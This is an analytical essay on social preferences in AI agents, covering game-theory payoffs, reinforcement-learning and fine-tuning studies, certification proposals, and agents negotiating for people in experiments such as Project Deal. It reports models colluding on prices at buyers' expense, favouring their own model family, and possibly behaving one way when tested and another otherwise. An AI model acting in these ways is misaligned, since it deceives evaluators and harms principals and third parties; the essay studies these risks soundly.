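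### Whether fictional credits measure anything

The role-play objection applies here too, because nobody really pays these models or shuts them down. Their choices may only reflect what fits such a story. Perrault and Wilder accept that it is unclear what models want and that money can't motivate them as it does people. Researchers can either rely on models to treat the credits as valuable or train them to want a fictional currency. Nobody yet knows which approach better predicts behaviour in other settings.

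Their main reply is that models constantly infer what kind of behaviour a situation calls for, in real use as well as in experiments. If a model acts on such an inference when it could do serious harm or good, its behaviour matters whether or not we call it role-play. This is a good reason not to dismiss what models do in a realistic role, but a weaker defence of this experiment, because a model may infer one thing from a story about credits and another from a real negotiation.

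Perrault and Wilder caution that changes in framing or in the suggested role can dramatically alter what current models do, and that results from such a simple environment may not carry over to others. They present the experiment mainly as a way to develop methods for later models, which they expect to have more stable dispositions. An agent that works as a long-term employee, for example, would be less useful if its attitude to other agents changed with every prompt, so developers have a reason to train for stability. As a next step, Perrault and Wilder propose finding out when motives inferred from simple tests predict what agents do in much more realistic ones.

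## Training agents to care about others' outcomes

Developers who can give an agent a stable disposition also have to decide what it should be. To encourage cooperation, it seems natural to train agents to give weight to what others receive. Some social preferences of this kind lead agents to cooperate, but others do not, even in the simplest dilemma.

### How a social preference changes the dilemma

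Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. Suppose an agent adds w times the other's payoff to its own. (Its own payoff keeps its full weight here, so a w of 2/3 corresponds to a weight of 0.4 in Charness and Rabin's formula.)

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 × w to the agent and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates once w reaches 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5 × w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so a w of 1/4 is enough. An agent with a w above 2/3 therefore always cooperates, and one with a w below 1/4 always defects. In between, the agent cooperates with defectors and defects on cooperators, because it gives up only 1 unit to bring a defector 4 more, but would have to give up 2 units to bring a cooperator 3 more.

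An inequity-averse agent, by contrast, cooperates only if it expects its partner to cooperate. If its partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 5 × beta, so it cooperates if beta is at least 0.4. If its partner defects, cooperating would leave it with nothing and 5 units behind, so it defects whatever its alpha. The higher its alpha, the more confident it must be that its partner will cooperate. With a beta of 0.6, raising alpha from 0 to 1 raises the required probability of cooperation from 50 percent to 86 percent, the figure in the earlier example.

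| Agent | Partner cooperates: value of cooperating, defecting | Partner defects: value of cooperating, defecting | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3, 5 | 0, 1 | Always defects |
| w of 0.5 | 4.5, 5 | 2.5, 1.5 | Does the opposite of its partner |
| w of 1 | 6, 5 | 5, 2 | Always cooperates |
| Alpha of 1, beta of 0.6 | 3, 2 | −5, 1 | Does the same as its partner |

The material payoffs are the same in every row, but the agents are in effect playing different games. Two agents with a w of 0.5 are playing Chicken, in which each would like the other to give way. If they settle into a stable pattern, one cooperates and gets nothing while the other defects and gets 5. Two inequity-averse agents are playing a stag hunt, in which both cooperate if they trust each other and defect if they don't. The outcome therefore depends on how and how much the agents care about others, not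 only on whether they do. A developer who raised w from 0.2 to 0.5 in both agents would increase their joint earnings from 2 to 5, but one agent would get all 5.

### Agents that learned by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually learns to repeat the actions that raise it. Researchers can give such an agent a social preference by adding a term to its reward. Several groups did this between 2017 and 2020, using small neural networks that were not trained on human text.

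*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) starts with the stag hunt, a game in which each of two players either hunts a stag or forages. Hunting together gives the highest reward, foraging is safe, and hunting alone gives the lowest reward. Neither player has to sacrifice anything for the best outcome, but learners often fail to reach it because a little doubt about the partner makes hunting too risky, and each player's switch to foraging increases the other's doubt.

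Suppose that two players each earn 2 points by hunting together, while a player earns 1 point by foraging and loses 2 by hunting alone. A selfish player hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 75 percent likely to hunt. For a player that counts its partner's payoff as much as its own, the threshold is only 37.5 percent, because it also considers the points its partner would lose by hunting alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either player more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair learns to hunt. When they trained pairs of agents, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial.

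Making agents prosocial helped less consistently in larger groups. With five agents on a star-shaped network, making the central one prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted. When all five were connected to each other, making one agent prosocial had little effect. In a game where the least diligent of five players determined everyone's return, coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial.

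Whether one prosocial agent helped also depended on what the agents experienced while learning. In one game on a small grid, a plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it young, but 2 points to both players if someone picked it ripe. One prosocial agent helped in this game because random play often led agents to ripe plants and the other player could easily learn from its patience. In another game, a stag chased the nearest agent. That agent usually ran into the stag alone while still exploring and learned to avoid it, whether or not it was prosocial.

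In a stag hunt, a player that expects its partner to cooperate has its own reason to cooperate. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) studied two games without that incentive. Five agents moved around a grid and earned 1 point for each apple they ate. In Cleanup, apples grew only if somebody left the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grew back faster when other apples were nearby, and if the agents ate every apple in a patch, it never recovered. Agents could also fine each other, which took 1 point from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from its target. Selfish agents did badly in both games.

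The researchers tested Fehr and Schmidt's two penalties separately, adding each to the reward. Aversion to being ahead worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents took on most of the cleaning, but it helped only slightly in Harvest. Aversion to being behind did not help in Cleanup. In Harvest it worked even when only one agent had it, because that agent fined agents that ate too much. The orchard survived, but the group lost a huge number of points to the fines.

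These penalties probably did more than change which outcome the agents ranked highest. The strongest results came with a beta of 0.05, far below the 0.4 that would change a choice in the prisoner's dilemma. The penalty used a running total of recent rewards, so a single apple could add to an agent's penalty for many steps. It also began as soon as an agent overate or shirked, long before the orchard failed. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. The social preference seems to have worked largely as an early warning for agents that were bad at connecting their actions with distant consequences. An agent that already plans well may gain less from it.

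Both studies gave the agents in a group either one kind of concern or none. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a mixture works better. They gave each agent a social value orientation as a target for how reward should be distributed. At 0 degrees, the target was for the agent to get all the reward. At 45 degrees, it was for the others to get as much on average as the agent did, and at 90 degrees, it was for the others to get everything. The further the actual distribution was from the target, the larger the agent's penalty. They trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time, in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples.

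The table shows the group's total return and, in brackets, how equally the agents shared it. An equality score of 1 means equal shares, and 0 means one agent got everything.

| Population | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0 degrees | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All at 45 degrees | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All at 90 degrees | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average of 45 degrees | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
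| Mixed, average of 75 degrees | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The populations of pure altruists earned a lot but shared it very unequally. Each agent preferred the others to have the apples, but some agents had to eat them, so a few specialised in eating while the rest served them. The mixed populations with an average of 75 degrees avoided this. In Cleanup, they earned more than three times as much as the altruists and shared it far more equally.

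McKee and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity, but their results are stronger evidence against pure altruism than for diversity. No uniform population had a target of 75 degrees, so the gain may come from agents being mostly instead of entirely altruistic. At 45 degrees, where both kinds of population were tested, the mixed population earned only slightly more than the uniform one. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets had no significant effect on the typical agent's return in Cleanup, and it helped a little in Harvest when the average target was high.

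### Teaching a language model a utility function

Changing a preference is harder in a language model, which already has dispositions from its earlier training. Persona prompts and control vectors can shift these dispositions while the model is running. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, changes the model itself.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, generated the examples from explicit utility functions. They first had GPT-4o play three games with varying payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma where the second player saw the first player's move, GPT-4o responded to cooperation by cooperating 98 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. Its choices hardly changed with the payoffs. Two smaller OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated.

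The researchers then trained two versions of GPT-4o. One was to maximise its own expected payoff, given what it believed about the other player. The other was to follow a rule inspired by Kant:

utility = (1 − kappa) × own expected payoff + kappa × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

They set kappa to 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma above, such an agent cooperates unless it is certain that its partner will too, in which case it is indifferent. But the formula puts no weight on the other player's payoff, so strictly speaking this is not a social preference, and the agent still acts selfishly in the dictator game. If it is equally likely to be the dictator or the recipient, and both players would keep the same share, it expects half the sum whatever that share is. The Kantian term therefore does not favour any division over another, and self-interest leads the agent to keep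 everything.

For each version, the researchers wrote 400 examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma, each with different payoffs, and computed the best strategy for both roles. The agent was to assume that others cooperate about as often as people had expected in an earlier experiment. In one illustration, mutual cooperation pays 81 each and mutual defection 38, while a lone defector gets 90 and the cooperator 34. A selfish second player always defects. A selfish first player expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting, so it cooperates. Each example included the full calculation and the answer. In four fifths of the examples, other motives, such as altruism or inequity aversion, would have led to a different choice.

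To measure the effect, the researchers fitted a formula that combines kappa with Fehr and Schmidt's alpha and beta:

| | Alpha | Beta | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Self-interested version (target) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested version (measured) | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Kantian version (target) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kantian version (measured) | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

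Training moved the Kantian version's kappa most of the way to its target, but its beta remained sizeable. The self-interested version's beta fell by nearly two thirds, but its kappa moved away from its target. Lu and colleagues suggest that their data may not separate kappa well from ordinary self-interest when an agent expects others to behave as it does. They treat the estimates as summaries of behaviour and do not claim to have identified the model's underlying preferences.

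Training still changed the model's behaviour substantially. The version trained to be self-interested never returned cooperation in the sequential prisoner's dilemma. The original GPT-4o, when prompted to earn as many points as possible for itself, returned cooperation nearly every time.

### Whether the training carries over

Training on one game can move behaviour in another away from the preference it was meant to teach. This happened in the ultimatum game, which neither version had trained on. In the harshest case, a responder could accept 15 points or reject the offer and get 10. Accepting gives the higher utility under both utility functions. GPT-4o accepted 54 percent of the time before training. Afterwards, the self-interested version never accepted and the Kantian version accepted 2 percent of the time.

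Lu and colleagues also asked the models about self-driving cars that must either sacrifice their passengers or kill a larger number of pedestrians. The self-interested version's willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives was 87.5 out of 100 when it imagined riding with a coworker, but 20 when it imagined riding with a family member. The researchers interpret the drop as self-interest responding to higher stakes. But the model was told to imagine itself in the car both times, so a purely selfish buyer should have rejected the car regardless of the other passenger. The Kantian version scored 67 and 66, close to the original model's 71 and 66, so its answers are little evidence of what the training did.

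More surprisingly, the fine-tuned model also did better on standard safety tests. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content, rose from 0.22 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 is completely safe. It also refused fewer harmless requests and gave fewer stereotyped answers, while its factual accuracy barely changed. It is hard to see why training on prisoner's dilemmas would do this. The examples taught the model to reason step by step as well as to follow a utility function, and either could have caused the improvement. Comparing it with a model trained on, say, 400 arithmetic problems would show whether the preference was responsible, but the researchers did not do this.

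### Certifying an agent's preferences

Three of the same researchers want to use these measurements in regulation. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* proposes that accredited evaluators test a model in economic games before a company deploys it, much as regulators stress-test banks. The evaluator would need to query the model but not see its code or training data. It would estimate the model's preferences, then check whether they predict behaviour in new games and in simulations of the market or institution where the agent will work.

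The required profile would depend on the job. An agent that sets prices should keep them close to competitive levels, one that allocates benefits should ignore irrelevant facts about the applicants, and one that manages other people's money should return money in a trust game. Each certificate would cover a particular model version, system prompt, set of tools and area of use, and would lapse when any of these changed.

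The proposal offers two incentives to take part. In the lighter version, if an agent caused harm, a court would presume that its developers had not been negligent unless someone showed otherwise. To qualify, developers would have to pass the tests, document them, and disclose information about the reward model used in training. In the stricter version, companies would have to insure high-impact systems, and insurers would have a reason to demand certificates before setting a premium.

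A developer could try to cheat by making a model recognise famous games and play them fairly. To counter this, the proposal is to vary payoffs and stories so much that nobody can prepare for every test, to look for fairness that doesn't respond to payoffs, and to treat deliberate test detection like the devices car makers have used to cheat emissions tests. These measures would catch a crude cheat, but a model that followed an acceptable utility function whenever it detected a test, and a different one otherwise, would be much harder to catch.

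A more basic difficulty is that the measurements may not yet be reliable enough to base legal consequences on. The proposal gives GPT-4o's alpha as 0.18, about the human level, citing a 2025 version of Lu and colleagues' study. In the 2026 version, the estimate is 0.04. Abels and colleagues also found a gap between menus and games, which shows that the estimates depend on the task. Testing in realistic simulations, as the proposal recommends, is therefore essential, because the estimated parameters alone would be a poor basis for a certificate.

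### Exploitation

A generous agent may be a bad one to deploy, even if its generosity has been measured perfectly. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that values the other player's payoff at more than 1/4 of its own (w > 1/4) cooperates even with a known defector, so it earns 0 and the defector earns 5. Suppose 80 percent of agents always cooperate, the rest always defect, and they meet at random. Cooperators average 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and defectors average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. Users who choose their agents by earnings will switch to defectors, which keep earning more than cooperators until everyone uses a defector and earns 1.

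Learning experiments support the worry that agents that care about others can be exploited. Hughes and colleagues call their agents with an aversion to being ahead "quite exploitable", since cooperation in Cleanup required most of the group to have it. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a prosocial agent that helps in a stag hunt may be exploited in a social dilemma. They suggest giving the partner's payoff no more weight than the agent's own, so that the agent sacrifices only when its partner gains at least as much as the agent loses. This limits wasteful sacrifices, but the agent still earns nothing against a defector.

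A better defence is to make concern conditional. Inequity-averse agents that can recognise each other would cooperate among themselves and defect on everybody else. If they made up 80 percent of the population, they would average 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, while the defectors would earn 1. Without recognition, they would lose this advantage. An 80 percent chance of meeting another inequity-averse agent is too low for an agent with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6 to cooperate, so the inequity-averse agents would defect even on each other.

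Credible certificates of agents' preferences could help by letting agents know whom they are dealing with. But a selfish agent would also learn which partners are unconditionally generous, so publishing preferences is safest for agents whose generosity depends on how others behave.

### Collusion

Agents that care about each other can also cooperate at other people's expense. Lu and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents that sold similar products and set prices over 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make. Two selfish sellers who met only once would charge 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and another encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. The average prices in the last 20 rounds were:

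| Pair of agents | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt mentioning undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Kantian version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The original GPT-4o, which was the most cooperative model in the prisoner's dilemma, colluded the most. With the prompt about long-run profit, its price was about four fifths of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. This would fit with kindness between sellers raising prices, but each figure comes from only three runs, and the models may differ in other ways, such as how well they work out the most profitable price.

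The researchers suggest that the Kantian version's low prices fit its moral outlook, but its utility function implies higher prices. A seller who considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price will conclude that both should charge the monopoly price. The function gives this consideration half the weight, which leads to a price of about 1.71 in the same market, even if the sellers meet only once. The training may have made the model more competitive, but not by teaching it this utility function.

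A social preference can have the same effect. If each seller maximizes its own profit plus half of the other's, the price is again about 1.71. If each seller also counts half of what buyers gain from the trade (the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay), the price drops to about 1.44, slightly below what selfish competitors would charge. Concern for others therefore need not lead to collusion if it extends to everyone the agents affect. But a buyer who isn't part of the conversation is easy to overlook, and training agents only on two-player games gives them no practice in considering anyone else.

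### Contracts and reputation

Another approach is to change agents' incentives rather than their preferences. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets selfish learning agents propose contracts that transfer reward between them depending on what each does. A contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it.

In our prisoner's dilemma, a contract could make a lone defector pay the cooperator 2.5 units. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 2.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from defecting. Two wholly selfish agents will therefore sign the contract and cooperate, since they earn 3 each with it and would earn 1 each without it.

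Christoffersen and colleagues proved that contracts work in many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. Rational selfish agents will always reach the highest possible total payoff if they can see everything that happens and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. In Cleanup, for example, an agent that wants to eat apples can pay another for each square of river it cleans. The researchers report that agents trained with such contracts did about as well as a single program controlling all of them.

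The proof assumes that nobody can break a contract, because the transfer is built into the agents' rewards. Outside a simulation, somebody has to observe what the agents did and collect the payment. The total also includes only the agents in the game. It again leaves out buyers, so two sellers could use a contract to keep prices high.

Social preferences still matter when agents can sign contracts. In the proof, the agent that proposes the contract takes all the gains, and the others end up no better off than without it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could charge its partner 2 units for signing. Both would then cooperate, leaving the proposer with 5 and the partner with 1, the same as the partner would have earned without the contract. Proposing a contract is much like making an offer in the ultimatum game. A partner with any aversion to being behind would reject this contract,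 and both would earn 1.

Reputation can also make selfish agents cooperate. Suppose future partners can see an agent's record and will defect on anyone who has ever defected. An agent that defects then gains 2 units now but loses 2 in every later round, so a selfish agent cooperates if each round is worth at least half as much to it as the one before. GPT-5.6 Sol was more generous when its choices were public, which suggests that some current models respond to this kind of incentive. Reputation won't restrain an agent that can start again under a new name or whose task is about to end.

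Contracts and reputation therefore work best when others can see what an agent does, so social preferences matter most for behavior that others can't see. Social preferences can also reduce the penalty a contract needs. A selfish agent will cooperate with a cooperator only if defecting means transferring at least 2 units to the victim. For an agent with a w of 0.5, a transfer of 1 unit is enough, so a penalty of 2 units would still work if the victim collected it only half the time.

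## Agents that act on behalf of people

In most of the experiments so far, agents gave away what counted as their own, but an agent that bargains for a person gives away that person's money. In Araujo and Uhlig's study, the smaller Llama offered about two thirds of the sum in the ultimatum game. If it had been negotiating for someone, that person would have kept about a third if the offer was accepted.

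An agent can also press too hard. The Business Times column *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes how Meta's Muse assistant found the columnist a cheaper plan from their own internet provider, then offered to call the company and "ask for the retention team". The same persistence could do real harm to a private seller who urgently needs money. In Dafoe and colleagues' terms, an agent that overpays has a vertical problem, with its principal, while one that presses the other side too hard creates a horizontal problem, between the two principals.

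### Whose weights the agent applies

The weight an agent gives to the other side's interests can come from its own disposition, its principal's social preferences or the norms of the setting. Suppose Maya sends an agent to buy a second-hand desk that is worth $100 to her. The seller is asking $75 but would take $40 because he is moving house tomorrow. His agent accidentally reveals this. Similar desks usually sell for $60, and people in this market think it shabby to pay less than that because the seller is in a hurry.

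Suppose Maya has a beta of 0.25. As in the dictator game, a beta below 0.5 is too low to make sharing worthwhile, so she would offer $40. Her agent treats her payoff as its own, but its training gave it a beta of 0.6, so it raises the price until both sides gain equally.

| Source of the weight | Offer | Maya gains | Seller gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's own preferences | $40 | $60 | $0 |
| Norm of the market | $60 | $40 | $20 |
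| Agent's disposition | $70 | $30 | $30 |

If the agent follows its own disposition, it costs Maya $30 compared with what she would have done herself. But if Maya had a beta of 0.6, she would want to offer $70 too, and the agent would be serving her well. A researcher can't tell from the offer alone where the weight came from, but could find out by changing one source at a time. If the agent still offers $70 for a more selfish principal and in markets with different customs, its own disposition is probably responsible.

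Even if Maya tells the agent what she wants, it may not follow her instructions closely. In Abels and colleagues' experiment, models followed extreme instructions much more closely than ones that asked for a balance, and most people probably want some balance.

Maya's agent may also have attachments that she doesn't share. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven settings where they dealt with other models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for instances of their own model family than for others. If this carried over to bargaining, Maya's agent would pay more to a seller whose agent ran on the same model. However, the settings included supporting a distressed subagent and designing experiments on other models, which are very different from haggling over a desk.

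The company that provides the agent also has its own interests. According to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), six banks, including Bank of America and ING, warn that an agent may favour products that earn its provider a higher commission. Under the voluntary principles they propose, agents would disclose whom they act for and how they decide, including which options are sponsored.

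### What people expect from someone else's agent

Norms for machines may differ from norms for people. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate how socially appropriate each whole-pound split of £10 would be in the dictator game, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Half rated splits chosen by a person, and half rated splits chosen by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer in their group, so they had a reason to report what people in general accept instead of their private opinion.

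An equal split was the most appropriate choice for both kinds of dictator. But participants judged eight of the eleven divisions less appropriate when a language model made them. In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to reject each offer in the ultimatum game. The table shows how the average ratings changed when a language model made the division or the offer instead of a person:

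| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | Appropriateness of giving it | Appropriateness of rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | No clear change |
| 2 | −0.17 | No clear change |
| 4 | −0.21 | No clear change |
| 5 | −0.20 | No clear change |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| 8 | No clear change | +0.15 |
| 10 | No clear change | +0.17 |

These changes are modest, since neighbouring points on the scale are 0.67 apart. Ratings fell even for the equal split, which isn't stingy, so part of the disapproval seems to be about leaving the decision to a machine at all. People may also expect more generosity from a machine, since ratings fell further for divisions that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient. Nearly twice as many participants gave the top rating to handing over the whole £10 when the dictator was a language model.

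Niszczota and Antoniou conclude from the second experiment that people find it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a person's. The difference was clear only for offers of more than half, and the norm hardly changed for low offers, so the result does little to show that people demand fairness from machines. Perhaps it is rude to turn down a person's generous offer, and people feel less obliged to be polite to a language model.

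Behaviour may change more than the norm does. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues (2025) in which people demanded a higher minimum share when a language model made the offer. A principal whose agent makes low offers therefore risks more rejections than if she made the same offers herself.

When a language model decided whether to accept an offer on someone's behalf, participants judged its rejections about as appropriate as a person's. So Maya's agent could refuse an outrageous price without breaking a norm, although it might face more criticism than she would for proposing one.

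### How people act through agents and towards them

Delegation can also change what principals choose. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*. Groups of six played a ten-round game in which each player started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round. If the group's contributions reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, each player had a 90 percent chance of losing it.

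In the comparison groups, 72 people played for themselves. Another 90 each chose one of five simple programs to play for them. Three programs always contributed the same amount, one contributed when the others had given enough in the previous round, and one contributed when they had not. Another 48 set the rules for their own program. More groups reached the target when programs played, whether participants had chosen a ready-made program or set the rules themselves.

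With so high a risk, even a selfish player should contribute her share if she can count on the others, so this doesn't show that delegation made people kinder. Choosing a program in advance may help because nobody can then stop contributing out of anger or fear halfway through. The samples were also small, with only eight groups of participants who set their own rules. Domingos and colleagues cite several negotiation studies with the opposite result, in which people designed agents that acted more like the selfish player of game theory than people do when they negotiate in person.

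The benefit shrank when three people played alongside three programs, even though the programs came from groups that had reached the target. Participants tended to assume that the programs contributed less than people did. Similarly, Domingos and colleagues cite a review of more than 90 experiments which found that people tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present. Researchers call people's reluctance to cooperate with machines the machine penalty.

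An agent's social preferences can remove this penalty, as Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly but Not When Acting Selfishly or Altruistically*. Their 1,152 participants played a social dilemma in which the two sides could talk first. One kind of agent tried to help its human partner, one looked after only itself, and one balanced its own interest against the common interest, with a slight preference for its own. Only the third kind, which the researchers called fair, got people to cooperate about as much as they do with each other, even though participants knew it was a machine and it sometimes broke its promises.

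The altruistic agent's failure suggests that an agent doesn't have to give everything away to win cooperation, which is good for principals. The altruistic agent may have failed because people saw that they could take advantage of it. The selfish agent's failure shows that selfishness can also hurt the principal, at least when the agent deals with a person who can refuse to cooperate.

People also choose whom to deal with, and an agent's score is only part of what they consider. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022), McKee, Bai and Fiske had 501 people play a two-person social dilemma with trained agents. How warm and competent an agent seemed predicted which agents people preferred, beyond what their scores together predicted. These impressions also predicted whether participants chose to play the next round with the same agent or alone.

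Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* describes a study by Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations over matters such as jobs and rents. Warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. This is evidence about how agents should talk, but it is weak evidence about how much they should concede, since a friendly agent can still hold out for the best price.

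### Stronger agents in a real market

Most bargaining experiments use imaginary goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 of the company's employees had agents trade their real belongings. Each participant had a budget of $100, and Claude briefly interviewed them about what to buy, what to sell and how to negotiate. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants met afterward to exchange the goods.

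The researchers also ran the market three more times without exchanging any goods. In two of the four runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another run. In the runs with both models, participants with Opus also completed about two more deals than those with Haiku.

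Participants with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. These averages can hide unfair deals, because ratings of deals that hurt buyers and deals that hurt sellers may cancel out. But participants weren't significantly more satisfied with Opus's deals either. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the overall result of the Opus run and 11 that of the Haiku run. If they had chosen at random, at least 17 would have preferred the Opus run about one time in six.

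Unlike real customers, these participants saw the results of all four runs before they answered. Someone whose agent sells her bike for $38 normally never learns that another agent would have got $65. That weakens an important protection for the losing side, since people can't reject or complain about a bad deal that looks fair to them.

Instructions had much less effect than the model. One participant wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews, and the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less.

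Instructions may still make a difference. With 69 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and people chose their own instructions, so the aggressive sellers may have differed in other ways. The agents did follow at least some instructions. When one participant asked for the style of a cowboy down on his luck, the agent kept it up throughout.

### What cooperative instructions changed

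A second experiment varied the agents' instructions directly. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open trading floor. Realtid reports that there were 201 participants and that half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were also told to make sure everyone got a book they liked.

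In *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Loupia (2026) reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Haiku with Opus made a difference of 0.12. Agents with cooperative instructions did, however, accept lower-ranked books twice as often. They gave up some of what their principals wanted for the sake of other people, but the loss was small on average.

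The score has an important weakness, because it used Claude's own ranking of the books for each person. To check such rankings, Anthropic asked participants to rank ten books themselves. The agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. This is a respectable result for a five-minute chat but a weak basis for a trade, because an agent that exchanges one of these books for another it ranks higher will leave its principal worse off about 39 percent of the time.

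The same uncertainty makes generosity hard to judge. An agent that accepts a lower-ranked book to please someone else may be making a sacrifice on its principal's behalf, or may be getting her the book she would have chosen. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals, and much less because of how they traded. A longer interview might therefore have helped participants more than any change in how hard their agents bargained.

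A book swap is also an easy test of loyalty, because readers want different books and many exchanges leave both sides better off. When two agents haggle over the price of a desk, every dollar one side gains comes from the other, so an agent that is considerate toward the other side could lower its principal's score by much more than 0.02 on such a scale.

### Two fair agents can miss a deal

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows why the two agents may disagree even if both follow the same fair rule. They have different information, so the rule can lead them to incompatible demands.

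Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a lamp, and both agents know it. Each agent must secure at least half of the gain from the trade for its principal. The seller's agent has studied the buyer's past purchases and thinks the lamp is worth $100 to her. It puts the total gain at $60 and won't sell for less than $70. The buyer's agent knows she already owns two lamps and puts the value at $80. It sees a total gain of $40 and won't pay more than $60. No sale takes place, although both agents believe a sale would create at least $40 of value. If each had demanded only 40 percent of the gain, they could have agreed on $64.

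The dispute here is about what the lamp is worth, so a certificate proving that the seller's agent follows the half-and-half rule would not help. Xie finds that verification can recover such trades only when it covers the point in dispute. An agent that cares about the other side's outcome still needs a good estimate of that outcome.

### The case for following the principal

On one view, an agent should do what its principal wants within the law and leave the other side's interests to the other side's agent. Human representatives already have duties like this. An American stockbroker, for example, must seek the best available price for a client, as Realtid notes in its account of Project Swap. *Loyal Agent Evals* applies the same idea to AI, testing agents against a fiduciary's duty of loyalty in 40 consumer and 7 business scenarios.

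The best argument for this view is that an agent with its own ideas about fairness is easy to exploit. Maya's agent offers a price halfway between the desk's value to her and the lowest price the seller will take. If the seller's agent claims that his lowest price is $50 instead of $40, the offer rises from $70 to $75. Each dollar of exaggeration brings the seller 50 cents, so sellers' agents would learn to exaggerate, and Maya would pay extra to whoever did it most convincingly. She usually knows better than her agent whom she wants to help, and she can give the seller an extra $30 herself.

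It is also unclear whether a developer has the authority to make millions of agents a little more generous. Doing so moves money between strangers according to the developer's own idea of fairness, and none of the people who pay have agreed to it.

An agent can be loyal to a selfish principal without being ruthless. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010) with customers who had recently paid more for an item that was later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts ordered 14.8 percent less over the next 28 months. A seller's agent that charges each customer as much as possible today could therefore cost its principal money later. But this reason for restraint doesn't apply when the other side won't come back or, as in Project Deal, never finds out.

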